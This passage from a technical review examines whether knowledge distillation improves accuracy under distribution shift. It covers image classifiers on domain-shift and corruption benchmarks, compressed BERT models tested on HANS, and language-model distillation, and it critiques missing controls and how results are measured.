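| WRN-16-2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| WRN-40-2 | 3.5 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| MobileNet-S | 4.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| MobileNet-L | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The five other students gained 0.6 points on average. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because ResNet-34 is larger than ResNet-18 and the other four are smaller.

A weak baseline may explain part of ResNet-18's gain. The distilled student's 69.4% on sketches was a gain of 9.7 points, which implies 59.7% for the undistilled one. Lee, Kim and Kwak (2022), in *Cross-Domain Ensemble Distillation for Domain Generalization*, report 69.2% on sketches for an undistilled ResNet-18, and 79.5% on PACS overall. Against their baseline, the distilled student's lead shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.6 on PACS, and from 2.0 points to 0.7 on OfficeHome, where their baseline reached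 64.7%.

This comparison may understate the benefit of distillation, since a better training procedure might also help the distilled student. When Zhang and colleagues added random cropping and flipping, their distilled PACS student rose to 83.2%. They don't report an undistilled student with the same changes, so it is unknown how much distillation would still help if both students were trained well.

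Other training choices affected accuracy far more than the teacher did. Without ImageNet pretraining, accuracy on PACS fell from 81.1% to 38.2%, a loss about eight times as large as the gain from distillation. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with the Adam optimiser lowered it to 61.6%. Pretraining also makes PACS a weaker test of unfamiliar inputs than it seems, because photographs are not really a new domain for a student pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet-18 gained only 0.2 points on them.

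In *On-Device Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provide an independent check with a much smaller student. Their MobileNetV3-Small student has 1.5 million parameters, while its ResNet-50 teacher has 25.6 million. They used τ = 4 and weighted the hard labels at only 0.1.

The researchers used PACS, OfficeHome and a benchmark they built, DOSCO-2k, which draws on seven image collections, including ones of aircraft, cars and pets. They used a scene-recognition network to group the images of each class by setting, then put half of the groups in the training set and the other half in the test set.

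| Data set | Teacher | Undistilled baseline | Plain distillation | Gain (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSCO-2k | 60.2% | 42.9% | 47.4% | 4.5 | 26% |
| PACS | 82.1% | 72.3% | 73.6% | 1.3 | 13% |
| OfficeHome | 64.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 2.3 | 21% |

Distillation improved results on all seven DOSCO-2k collections by 1.3 to 8.4 points. Three methods designed for shifted data raised the average by only 1.0 to 1.5 points, though one beat distillation on PACS. The direction of the ShiftKD result therefore seems reliable, but the 78% figure for PACS does not.

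Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also found that distilled students trailed their teacher by more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. They suggest that students fall behind because they never learn how the teacher responds to unfamiliar images. However, the gap between large and small networks also widened without distillation. Networks trained on hard labels differed by 13.4 points on ordinary images (77.4% for ResNet-50 and 64.0% for MobileNetV3-Small) and by 17.3 points on shifted ones. Small networks may therefore lose more accuracy under shift whatever their training targets.

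### What the student copies

Zhang and colleagues compared plain distillation with 15 more elaborate methods, most of which also make the student match the teacher's internal features or the relations between examples. None had a higher average than plain distillation over the five data sets, and only two matched it. Three did worse than training without a teacher. One of these was FitNets, which trains the student to copy features from the middle of the teacher. It averaged 51.0%, compared with 53.8% for the undistilled student and 56.3% for plain distillation.

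Zhang and colleagues tested this on PACS by adding feature matching at one of four stages of the network. Matching the first, second or third stage lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 75.7%, 71.7% and 72.3% respectively, all below the undistilled baseline. Matching the last stage raised it to 82.1%. A plausible reason is that early stages represent textures and other stylistic details, which change between photographs and sketches, while the last stage represents something closer to the object's identity. But the elaborate methods mostly used the loss weights from their original papers, which were tuned for ordinary data, so some of them might do better with new weights.

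A more accurate teacher did not reliably help either. A ResNeXt-50 teacher reached 83.3% accuracy on PACS, slightly more than the ResNet-50 teacher, but its ResNet-18 student reached only 78.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a teacher trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which adds a penalty to the loss unless the same final classifier is best in every training domain. This should make the teacher less likely to use features such as colour. Replacing the ordinary teacher with an IRM teacher improved the student by 1.1 points on ColorMNIST and 0.2 on OfficeHome.

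They conclude that a student can hardly avoid picking up its teacher's biases. The experiment is a weak test of that, because the IRM teacher had little extra robustness to pass on. It scored 26.6% on ColorMNIST and 70.3% on OfficeHome, compared with 23.8% and 70.2% for the ordinary teacher.

### Does distillation backfire under shift?

In Zhang and colleagues' main table, distilled students do better than undistilled ones on all five data sets, and the paper's conclusion recommends distillation to anyone who wants a robust small model. Yet the paper also states that "dark knowledge", the information in the teacher's soft targets, is useful on ordinary data but "has the opposite effect under distribution shift", because the teacher may have learned context and style, which the student then overfits. If this were true of accuracy, the distilled students should have done worse.

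The paper does contain some narrower evidence of harm. WRN-16-2 lost 7.1 points on sketches, and copying early features hurt ResNet-18. The information identity that Zhang and colleagues use to explain the effect allows for a misleading teacher, but it doesn't show that these teachers misled their students.

ColorMNIST is a poor test of whether a bad teacher lowers a student's accuracy. The teacher is wrong about nearly nine digits in ten, but the student scores only 11% even without distillation. A network that relied entirely on colour would score 10%, so the student's accuracy has almost no room to fall. Distillation did make the student more confident in its wrong answers. A fairer test of accuracy would use a student that avoids the misleading feature when it learns without a teacher, as in Ojha and colleagues' experiment on faces.

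The weaker claim that distillation helps less on shifted data than on ordinary data could still be true. Testing it would require the same students' accuracy on ordinary test images, which Zhang and colleagues do not report alongside these results.

### Two missing controls

Effective robustness also cannot be estimated because in-distribution accuracy figures are missing, so it is unclear how much, if any, of ResNet-18's 5.1-point gain on PACS comes from higher accuracy in general.

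The other missing control is a label-smoothed student. Müller and colleagues compared smoothed and distilled students, but only on ordinary test images. Little evidence exists on how label smoothing affects robustness to distribution shift.

Lee and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained on the three PACS domains other than photographs classified 96.0% of photographs correctly with hard labels and 95.6% with label smoothing. This suggests that smoothing helps little, but pretraining leaves less room for improvement on photographs than on the other domains. Smoothing did raise accuracy on adversarially perturbed photographs, from 39.6% to 43.5% under a simple attack and from 16.3% to 20.2% under a stronger one.

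*Domain-Generalizable Multiple-Domain Clustering* (2023) compares no smoothing, uniform smoothing and smoothing based on the model's own predictions. Average accuracies on unseen domains were, in that order, 49.0%, 51.6% and 51.8% on PACS, and 25.0%, 25.0% and 25.5% on OfficeHome. Nearly all of uniform smoothing's gain on PACS came from photographs, where accuracy rose by almost ten points, while accuracy on art fell by two. The task was to group images without labels, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary classifiers, but they hint that adapting the smoothing to each image adds little over uniform smoothing.

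Lee and colleagues' own method, a form of self-distillation without a separate teacher, is more informative about regularisation. For each class, it averages the current model's logits over images from different domains, softens the average with τ = 4, and trains the model's prediction for each image towards it. A photograph and a sketch of a dog thus share one soft target. If the model likens the photograph to a horse and the sketch to an elephant, training towards the shared target reduces this style-related difference between the predictions.

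This method alone raised accuracy from 75.9% to 81.7% on PACS cartoons and from 49.4% to 55.2% on OfficeHome clip art. Average entropy on the training images also rose, from 0.01 to 0.38 on PACS and from 0.25 to 0.92 on OfficeHome. The method used no better teacher, so the gain cannot have come from knowledge inherited from one.

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to higher entropy, which they connect with flat minima. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. But other methods for finding flat minima did worse on the cartoons and did not make the network's features for the training and test domains more alike. Soft targets alone therefore seem insufficient, and sharing targets across domains probably accounts for much of the improvement.

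### Corrupted images

Image corruptions allow a clearer comparison, because results on the clean versions of the same test images show how much each student gained in general. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (Raza, Tariq and Son, 2026) mainly presents a new method, but its tables also include students trained on hard labels and by plain distillation at τ = 4.

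The students were trained on clean CIFAR-100 images and tested on 15 corruptions at the highest severity. The table gives mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better.

| Teacher → student | Clean accuracy, hard labels | Clean accuracy, distilled | Gain (points) | mCE, hard labels | mCE, distilled | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 78.8% | 80.2% | 1.4 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 0.8 |
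| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 73.3% | 74.7% | 1.4 | 95.9 | 93.7 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-32×4 → ResNet-8×4 | 71.9% | 73.3% | 1.4 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 1.5 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-40-1 | 71.5% | 73.4% | 1.9 | 93.7 | 92.2 | 1.5 |
| VGG-13 → VGG-8 | 71.1% | 73.7% | 2.6 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 1.4 |
| WRN-40-2 → ShuffleNetV2 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 3.5 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 1.6 |

These mCE values presumably follow Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition, which divides a model's error on each corruption by a reference network's error before averaging. They can't be plain error rates, because an error of 99.6% would be worse than random guessing among 100 classes. Under that definition, one point of mCE corresponds to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

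Distillation improved both measures in every pair. On average, clean accuracy rose by 2.0 points and mCE fell by 1.5, so accuracy on corrupted images probably rose by less than accuracy on clean ones. In relative terms, clean error fell by 5% to 9% and corruption error by only 1% to 2%. The distilled students are more accurate on corrupted images, but these results are not evidence that distillation protects against corruption in particular.

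A formal estimate of effective robustness isn't possible from these six pairs, because clean accuracy hardly predicts mCE across their architectures. The undistilled VGG-8 and ResNet-18 both have an mCE of 87.0, although ResNet-18 is almost eight points more accurate on clean images. The choice of student changes mCE by up to 12.6 points, while distillation changes it by at most 2.2.

Raza and colleagues' results also show that soft targets can make corruption robustness worse. In CkptKD, one of their comparison methods, the student imitates an early version of the teacher. CkptKD students had a higher mCE than students trained on hard labels in five of the six pairs. The WRN-16-2 student, for example, had an mCE of 99.1 instead of 95.9 and a clean accuracy of 71.3% instead of 73.3%.

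This is hard to explain if distillation works only as regularisation. It also contrasts with the success Yuan and colleagues had on clean images with barely trained teachers, though their tuning may have limited the harm from bad teachers.

Raza and colleagues believe that networks rely on texture, colour and background early in training and rely on them less later. Their own method, anti-shortcut distillation, trains the student's features to resemble those of the final teacher but not those of a teacher version saved 15% of the way through training. It also limits how far the student's features can point in the directions that changed most between the two teacher versions. Compared with plain distillation, this lowered mCE in five of the six pairs but raised it for WRN-16-2. The idea is plausible, but it reduced mCE on these corruptions by only 0.3 points on average.

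Studies that combine distillation with mixup report larger gains on some corruptions, but the effects of the two methods are difficult to separate. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, a ShuffleNetV1 student trained with both was more accurate and better calibrated on images with added snow or frost than the undistilled student, the student distilled without mixup, and the teacher. Adding cutout, which blanks out part of each image, did not work well.

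Medina and colleagues found that all four of their mixup-distilled students did worse than the baseline on pixelated images once the pixelation was severe enough. The student of the weakest teacher fell behind at the second of five severity levels, and the students of the two strongest teachers fell behind at the fourth. The researchers think this happened because the students rely on smooth transitions, which pixelation destroys. The paper is inconsistent about whether the baseline used mixup, which makes it even harder to attribute the gains on other corruptions to the teacher.

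Few studies have tested label smoothing directly on corrupted images. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) studied a version that softens the label more when an augmentation alters the training image more severely. One variant uses another model's outputs to set the amount of smoothing, as distillation might, but ignores how that model distributes probability among the wrong classes. The benefits shrink when training combines several augmentations, so smoothing and varied training images may provide some of the same benefit.

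Results on corruptions may not carry over to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

### ImageNet students at similar ordinary accuracy

A few ImageNet experiments come closer to measuring effective robustness. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. Their ordinary accuracies were almost identical, at 76.9% and 76.8%, but DeiT-S did better on shifted images. It scored 9.0 points higher on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and 4.7 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet, which removes local texture. Its corruption error on ImageNet-C was 9.9 points lower.

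A ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S still trailed its teacher by 7.0, 6.2 and 3.2 points. These gaps were between a fifth and two fifths smaller than in the original comparison, but some of the reduction may not be due to distillation, because the original comparison used different training procedures for the two networks. Bai and colleagues conclude that the transformer's robustness comes mainly from its architecture. If so, a student trained on the transformer's outputs for ordinary training images gains only a minor part of that robustness.

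A teacher with much broader training can improve robustness more. Zhou and colleagues distilled a version of CLIP into a ResNet-50, which reached 32.2% accuracy on sketches, against 24.0% for the baseline, while its ordinary accuracy hardly changed (76.4% against 76.1%). This student also trained on perturbed images, so the gain is not due to soft targets alone.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, measured effective robustness explicitly. They used CLIP and other pretrained models as teachers and gave each student its teacher's architecture but random initial weights. They trained the student to minimise the Euclidean distance between its internal representation of each training image and the teacher's. They then trained a linear classifier on top of each model's representation, using labels from ordinary training data. The experiments covered six teachers and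 eight shifted data sets, five of them based on ImageNet.

The students were consistently more robust than standard models with the same accuracy on ordinary images. On the ImageNet sets, they closed about half the gap in effective robustness between standard models and the pretrained teachers. They did worse on DomainNet and on iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from camera traps. The students nearly matched their teachers on ordinary images, so a general failure of distillation does not explain the remaining gap in robustness.

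The gain comes from the knowledge of a teacher trained on far more varied data. It cannot come from smoothing, because this form of distillation doesn't use soft class probabilities.

To explain the gap that remained, the paper analyses a two-layer network on a simplified task. Each input combines core features, which determine the label, with background features, which have nothing to do with it:

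$$x = \sum_{j\in\text{core}} y\,z_j m_j + \sum_{j\in\text{background}} z_j m_j$$

Here $y$ is the label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The $m_j$ are separate directions in the input, and the strengths $z_j$ lie between 0 and 1 in training. At the start of training, a linear model changes its weight on a background feature in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[y z_j]$, which is zero because the examples of the two classes cancel out.

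The neurons in most deep networks are not linear. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, and it then learns nothing from that example. Suppose a neuron is active only on examples of the class +1. Its weight on the background feature changes in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(y=1)\,y\,z_j\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z_j] > 0$$

so the neuron learns the background feature along with the core ones, even though that feature does not predict the label. If the core features contribute 2 to the neuron's input and the background contributes 1.5, the input in training is 3.5. When the background features change sign at test time, it drops to 0.5, and a slightly larger change would switch the neuron off.

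This failure differs from the one in Colored MNIST, where colour does predict the label in training. It might explain how a student can match a robust teacher closely on training images and still respond differently when the background changes. The theorem concerns a network trained on labels, so applying it to distilled students is an extrapolation. That extrapolation is consistent with Phuong and Lampert's result that a linear student with enough data recovers its teacher exactly, because linear networks don't pick up background features in this way.

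## Text classifiers and language models tested under distribution shift

Distilled text models usually perform at least as well on unfamiliar data as undistilled models of the same size, but the gains are often small. The main warning against distillation is based on comparisons between small students and a larger teacher. Many recent papers on language models use "distillation" to mean training on text generated by a teacher model, which can have quite different effects from training on soft targets.

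### Compressed BERT models and shortcuts

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) tested compressed versions of BERT on data designed to make shortcuts fail. One task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, pairs that share many words are usually labelled "follows", so a classifier can do well by counting shared words.

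HANS is a set of 30,000 artificial sentence pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" shares most of its words with "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. This is a correlation shift, like the reversed colours in ColorMNIST. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

BERT scored 84.2% on ordinary MNLI data and 59.8% on HANS. DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters to BERT's 109 million, scored 82.3% and 51.2%. It therefore lost 1.9 points on ordinary data and 8.6 on HANS. To summarise such differences, Du and colleagues take the share of accuracy that a model loses under shift and divide it by the share that BERT loses:

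$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ordinary}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}}, \qquad \text{relative bias} = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{compressed}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{BERT}}}$$

On HANS, BERT's accuracy falls from 84.2% to 59.8%, a fractional loss of 0.290. The accuracy of a network made of BERT's first six layers falls from 80.8% to 51.6%, a fractional loss of 0.361. Dividing this loss by BERT's gives the network a relative bias of 1.247. For DistilBERT, the rounded accuracies give a relative bias of 1.304, slightly more than the 1.289 that Du and colleagues report.

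The table shows their four small models, each with 66 million parameters. The last column averages results on MNLI, FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and QQP (recognising duplicate questions).

| Model | Teacher in pretraining | MNLI | HANS | Relative bias, MNLI | Relative bias, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Yes | 82.3% | 51.2% | 1.289 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | Yes | 83.1% | 51.4% | 1.309 | 1.162 |
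| First six layers of BERT | No | 80.8% | 51.6% | 1.247 | 1.155 |
| Six-layer network pretrained from scratch | No | 81.6% | 52.2% | 1.229 | 1.130 |

Du and colleagues conclude that compression itself contributes significantly to the low robustness. The results for their undistilled models suggest that small size accounts for nearly all of it. The truncated BERT was trained without a teacher, and its average relative bias was within 0.007 of those of both distilled models. The network pretrained from scratch did somewhat better, but on duplicate questions it had a higher relative bias than either distilled model (1.045, against 1.006 and 1.039).

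The MNLI column is also a poor guide to which small model is most biased. All four score so close to chance on HANS that higher MNLI accuracy increases their relative bias. If HANS accuracy stayed at 51.5%, raising MNLI accuracy from 80.8% to 83.1% would raise relative bias from 1.25 to 1.31, which is the whole difference between the truncated BERT and MiniLM. The four models' HANS scores differ by only 1.0 point, while Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found a standard deviation of 1.1 points across five training runs of the same BERT model.

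Parameter count alone doesn't explain the loss. Du and colleagues removed 40% of BERT's weights but kept all twelve layers, and the resulting model, which was about as large as DistilBERT, scored 54.7% on HANS.

This comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of soft targets for a task, because DistilBERT and MiniLM had a teacher only during general pretraining. Du and colleagues then trained every model on the three tasks with hard labels.

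Comparing a student with its teacher is useful when deciding whether to replace a large model with a small one. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a student can match its teacher's main score while losing robustness or calibration. Wang cites tests of distilled code models that found up to a 285% greater drop in performance under adversarial attack. Determining whether distillation caused such a loss requires comparing the student with an undistilled model of the same size.

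### Softer targets for easy examples

Du and colleagues' remedy uses soft targets for the task, and they tested its instance-specific smoothing directly on shifted data. They reasoned that small models become overconfident on examples they can solve with a shortcut, so the teacher's targets should be softer on those.

One method for finding easy examples prunes BERT to five levels and records the loss on each training example at each level. Examples count as easy if their loss hardly varies between levels and hard if it varies a lot. On MNLI development data, this method agreed 82.8% of the time with an existing division into easy and hard examples, which is based on whether a classifier can predict the label from the second sentence alone.

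If $v_i$ is the variance of the losses for example $i$, its difficulty is

$$d_i = a + (1-a)\,\frac{v_i - v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

where $a$ is 0.5 for MNLI, 0.3 for FEVER and 0.2 for QQP. The target for class $k$ is then

$$s_{i,k} = \frac{(p^t_{i,k})^{d_i}}{\sum_j (p^t_{i,j})^{d_i}}$$

This amounts to softening only the teacher's outputs, with a separate temperature of $1/d_i$ for each example. If the teacher outputs (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), the target for the hardest MNLI example is unchanged, while the target for the easiest becomes (0.76, 0.16, 0.08). The student's loss weights these targets by 0.9 and the hard labels by 0.1.

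The next table gives results for MiniLM. The symmetric FEVER set contains claims whose wording no longer predicts the label. Focal loss and "just train twice" put more weight on hard examples and use no soft targets.

| Training of MiniLM on the task | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER (version 1) | Relative bias, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 83.1% | 51.4% | 84.2% | 53.4% | 1.162 |
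| Focal loss | 83.2% | 55.6% | 83.8% | 54.7% | 1.089 |
| Just train twice | 82.8% | 55.7% | 83.5% | 53.8% | 1.083 |
| Distillation | 83.1% | 53.7% | 83.8% | 56.5% | 1.103 |
| Distillation, all targets smoothed equally | 82.7% | 53.8% | 83.7% | 56.9% | 1.085 |
| Distillation, easy examples smoothed more | 83.7% | 57.8% | 85.3% | 58.0% | 1.041 |

Plain distillation raised HANS accuracy by 2.3 points without changing MNLI accuracy, so the gain can't come from better general accuracy. Smoothing every target equally added almost nothing on HANS, but smoothing according to difficulty added another 4.1 points. The pruned BERT showed the same pattern, with 54.7% on hard labels, 56.2% with distillation, 56.5% with equal smoothing and 58.6% with the full method.

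However, the equal smoothing was very mild. It used $d = 0.9$ for every example, which turns (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) into (0.93, 0.05, 0.02). On MNLI, the full method gives an example $d_i = 0.9$ only if its variance lies 80% of the way from the lowest to the highest. If most examples fall well below that, the full method smooths much more on average, and some of its advantage may come from the amount of smoothing. Focal loss also gained 4.2 points on HANS without a teacher, so much of the benefit on that test may come from knowing which examples are hard.

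Utama and colleagues had used a similar method a year earlier, with BERT as both teacher and student. They first train a weak classifier on surface features such as word overlap. They then raise the teacher's probabilities to the power $1-\beta_i$, where $\beta_i$ is the probability the weak classifier gives to the correct label, and rescale them to sum to 1. When $\beta_i$ is 0.8, the teacher output (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) becomes (0.52, 0.27, 0.21).

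This raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MNLI accuracy at 84.3%. It also lowered ECE on ordinary MNLI data from 9.0% to 5.4%. Plain self-distillation reached 64.4% on HANS and 84.6% on MNLI. The teacher and student had the same architecture and training data, so the 3.3-point gain on HANS is some of the better evidence that regularisation alone can help under shift.

But the method can smooth the targets too much. On the duplicate-question task, the weak classifier gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of training examples, compared with 12% on MNLI, so many targets were nearly uniform. Accuracy on deliberately confusing non-duplicate question pairs rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, and accuracy on ordinary duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) extends the approach to shortcuts that nobody has identified in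 advance.

Both methods soften the targets for easy examples, whereas Zhang and Sabuncu improved ordinary accuracy by softening them for ambiguous ones. The two findings are compatible because when a shortcut makes an example easy in training, confidence based on that example is unjustified once the shortcut fails. A smoothing rule tuned on ordinary data could therefore be wrong for a correlation shift.

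### New genres and new subjects

Distillation has also improved accuracy on text from new sources. In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, Stacey and Rei (2023) trained TinyBERT, which has only 4.4 million parameters, on sentence pairs based on image captions and tested it on MNLI, which includes genres such as magazine articles. The distilled model's results are averages over ten runs.

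| Test data | BERT teacher | TinyBERT, hard labels | TinyBERT, distilled | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.6% | 78.3% | 80.3% | 17% |
| Ordinary source, hard examples | 80.3% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 13% |
| MNLI, mismatched genres | 75.0% | 55.5% | 57.7% | 11% |
| MNLI, matched genres | 75.0% | 54.2% | 55.8% | 8% |

The student gained 1.6 to 3.0 points on every test but closed a smaller share of the gap to its teacher on the new genres. Stacey and Rei also tried raising all the teacher's probabilities to the power 0.9, and no score changed by more than 0.05 points. Self-distillation of BERT and of DeBERTa, a stronger model, added 0.3 to 0.5 points on the new genres. These gains may not carry over to standard distillation, because Stacey and Rei use a squared-error loss and ignore the teacher on some labelled examples, namely those where the teacher is wrong and gives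 the correct class no more probability than the student does.

Sultan, Sil and Florian (2022), in *Not to Overfit or Underfit the Source Domains?*, found larger gains in question answering, where the model has to pick out the words of a passage that answer a question. They used six training sets, including news articles and web search results, and six test sets from other sources, such as biomedical papers, film plots and school textbooks. They trained six models with each method, leaving out a different training set each time.

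All the students were BERT-base models, and the teacher was BERT-large, which is about three times the size. Distillation raised F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, from 75.0 to 76.4 on familiar sources and from 53.1 to 56.2 on unfamiliar ones. The student improved on all six unfamiliar sets, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. When the teacher also answered 500,000 machine-written questions per training set, F1 rose to 77.2 on familiar sources and 57.6 on unfamiliar ones.

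Sultan and colleagues emphasise that the relative gain was three times as large on unfamiliar sources (5.8%) as on familiar ones (1.9%). Much of this difference comes from the lower starting score on unfamiliar sources. Distillation closed 5.6% of the gap to a perfect score on familiar sources and 6.6% on unfamiliar ones. Effective robustness is unknown because they report no teacher score on unfamiliar sources, which would have helped to show how much an undistilled model gains there as its ordinary F1 rises.

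They interpret their result as evidence that small models underfit their training data, and that a teacher helps by making the student learn more from it. Three methods designed to stop models from overfitting their training domains gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points on unfamiliar sources, and adding any of them to distillation made the results slightly worse. This counts against the explanation that distillation helps by regularising across domains, but it doesn't count against regularisation in general. The evidence of underfitting is a lower score on held-out validation questions, but a model that had overfitted individual training questions would also score lower on those.

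Their loss also differs from the standard one in that it uses no hard labels and trains the student to match the teacher's logits divided by a temperature. The temperature was 2 for plain distillation and 4 with the machine-written questions, so a student that matched perfectly would have smaller logits than its teacher and be less confident.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) are more pessimistic in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*. They compared distilled and undistilled models of several sizes on MNLI, duplicate-question detection and two image tasks, using ordinary training and eight methods for avoiding shortcuts. Distillation raised accuracy on ordinary data but changed average accuracy on the shifted text by at most about one percentage point in either direction. Larger teachers did not reliably help.

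Cheng and colleagues describe the undistilled models as less biased because their accuracy drops less under shift. By that measure, a student looks worse if its ordinary accuracy rises and its accuracy under shift stays the same. More worryingly, the distilled models made more confident predictions without becoming more accurate on the shifted data. Sultan's entropy measurements also suggest that distilled models are more confident.

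### Language models of equal size

The strongest evidence that soft targets can help on unfamiliar text comes from pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* compares distilled and undistilled language models of the same size, trained with the same data order and random seed. The students were trained on 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of educational web pages, at τ = 1. The tests used held-out pages from the same source and 11 other collections, including computer code, legal cases and news. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how poorly a model predicts the text.

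In one experiment, the teacher and student each had 1.7 billion parameters, were trained on 50 billion tokens, and differed only in random seed. Distillation reduced perplexity by 1.0% on familiar text and 3.5% on unfamiliar text. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher, distillation raised perplexity by 3.2% on familiar text but lowered it by 1.4% on unfamiliar text.

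Undistilled models in the same paper provide a rough trend for comparison. Doubling the training data of the 1.7-billion-parameter model reduced perplexity by 7% on familiar text and 11% on unfamiliar text. Using a 3.8-billion-parameter model instead reduced perplexity by 15% and 17%, respectively. The gains from distillation were skewed much more towards unfamiliar text, so the students probably have some effective robustness.

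This comparison is approximate because the researchers averaged percentage gains across the collections for distilled models but averaged perplexities for undistilled ones. They also chose the best weight on the teacher separately for each kind of test. With one weight for all tests, the gain from the equal-sized teacher on unfamiliar text was 3.0% instead of 3.5%. Without hard labels, the student did almost 6% worse on both kinds of text.

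The teacher is the same size as the student and has no advantage in capacity, which suggests that distillation acts as regularisation here. But the two models trained on text from the same pool in different orders and did not see identical sequences, so the teacher could pass on information from text that the student never saw. Training a third model with label smoothing would help to distinguish between these explanations.

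*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) includes a control for regularisation, although its students match internal representations instead of soft targets. The researchers taught facts about invented people, cities and countries to language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They then asked the models questions that required combining two facts, about people for whom the models had learned those facts only separately.

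The worst of the 160-million-parameter models answered 22.2% of questions correctly after ordinary training. Keeping its representations close to their original values, a form of regularisation, raised this to 25.6%. Matching a better model's representations at the same layer raised it to 40.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from the teacher rather than regularisation, even though teacher and student had the same size and pretraining data.

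After pretraining, the benefit of distillation seems to depend on what information the teacher adds to the student's data. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions. They tested the models on five general benchmarks, which are broader than the training tasks but not a controlled distribution shift. With 10,000 training examples, a 70-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same examples added up to 5 points. With all 939,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter student averaged 51.5 with distillation and 51.6 without it. In that setting, a teacher of the same size but with much broader training added about 4 points.

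### Sampled text is not the same as soft targets

Many language model students train on answers the teacher generates, treating them as hard labels, without using the teacher's probabilities. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) gives two practical reasons: the best teachers are often closed to outsiders, and running a teacher throughout training takes a lot of compute.

With unlimited samples, the two approaches are closely related. If the teacher samples a text $y$ from its own distribution and $y_{<n}$ is the part before token $n$, the student's average loss is

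$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^t}\bigl[-\log p(y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^t}\Bigl[\sum_n H\bigl(p^t(\cdot\mid y_{<n}),\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<n})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The right side is the soft-target loss at τ = 1, averaged over text the teacher generates. In practice the student usually trains on only a few samples. Each sample contains only one of the possible next words at each position, so the noise of hard labels returns. Selecting the teacher's best answers, or sampling mostly its likely words, also changes the distribution the student learns.

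The student is also trained only on the teacher's text, and may do badly after making a mistake that the teacher would not have made. On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own text, which the teacher evaluates. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses "off-policy" for training on either tokens or logits from the teacher, so the term alone doesn't indicate whether a student was trained on soft targets.

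Liu and colleagues compared training on five sampled answers per prompt with a method that uses the teacher's probabilities, partly on text written by the student. The two methods had similar average scores, 50.5 and 51.5 respectively. But on one test of instruction following, training on sampled answers scored 63.6, using the teacher's probabilities scored 69.0, and training without a teacher scored 69.5. On another such test, training on sampled answers scored slightly higher.

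For models that write out their reasoning, the choice of training text can matter more. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) tests a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general knowledge and legal questions outside its training domain. Accuracy was unstable when the model trained on a teacher's written reasoning, and drops in accuracy coincided with changes in answer length. Training the model on its own attempts preserved its abilities. Copying a teacher's reasoning can therefore make a student worse outside the training domain than it was before distillation, but this is not evidence that soft targets do so.

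Gains from on-policy methods need the same caution, since neither of the following results can be credited to softened labels. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 students learned from GPT-5-Chat without access to its probabilities. They outperformed both the original models and students trained on the teacher's answers, especially on unfamiliar prompts. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains Qwen3 models on a stronger model's actions. With unfamiliar search tools, these models did better than the base models or models trained with standard reinforcement learning. How they compared with models trained on the stronger model's written reasoning depended on model size.

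## Robust teachers and wider training inputs

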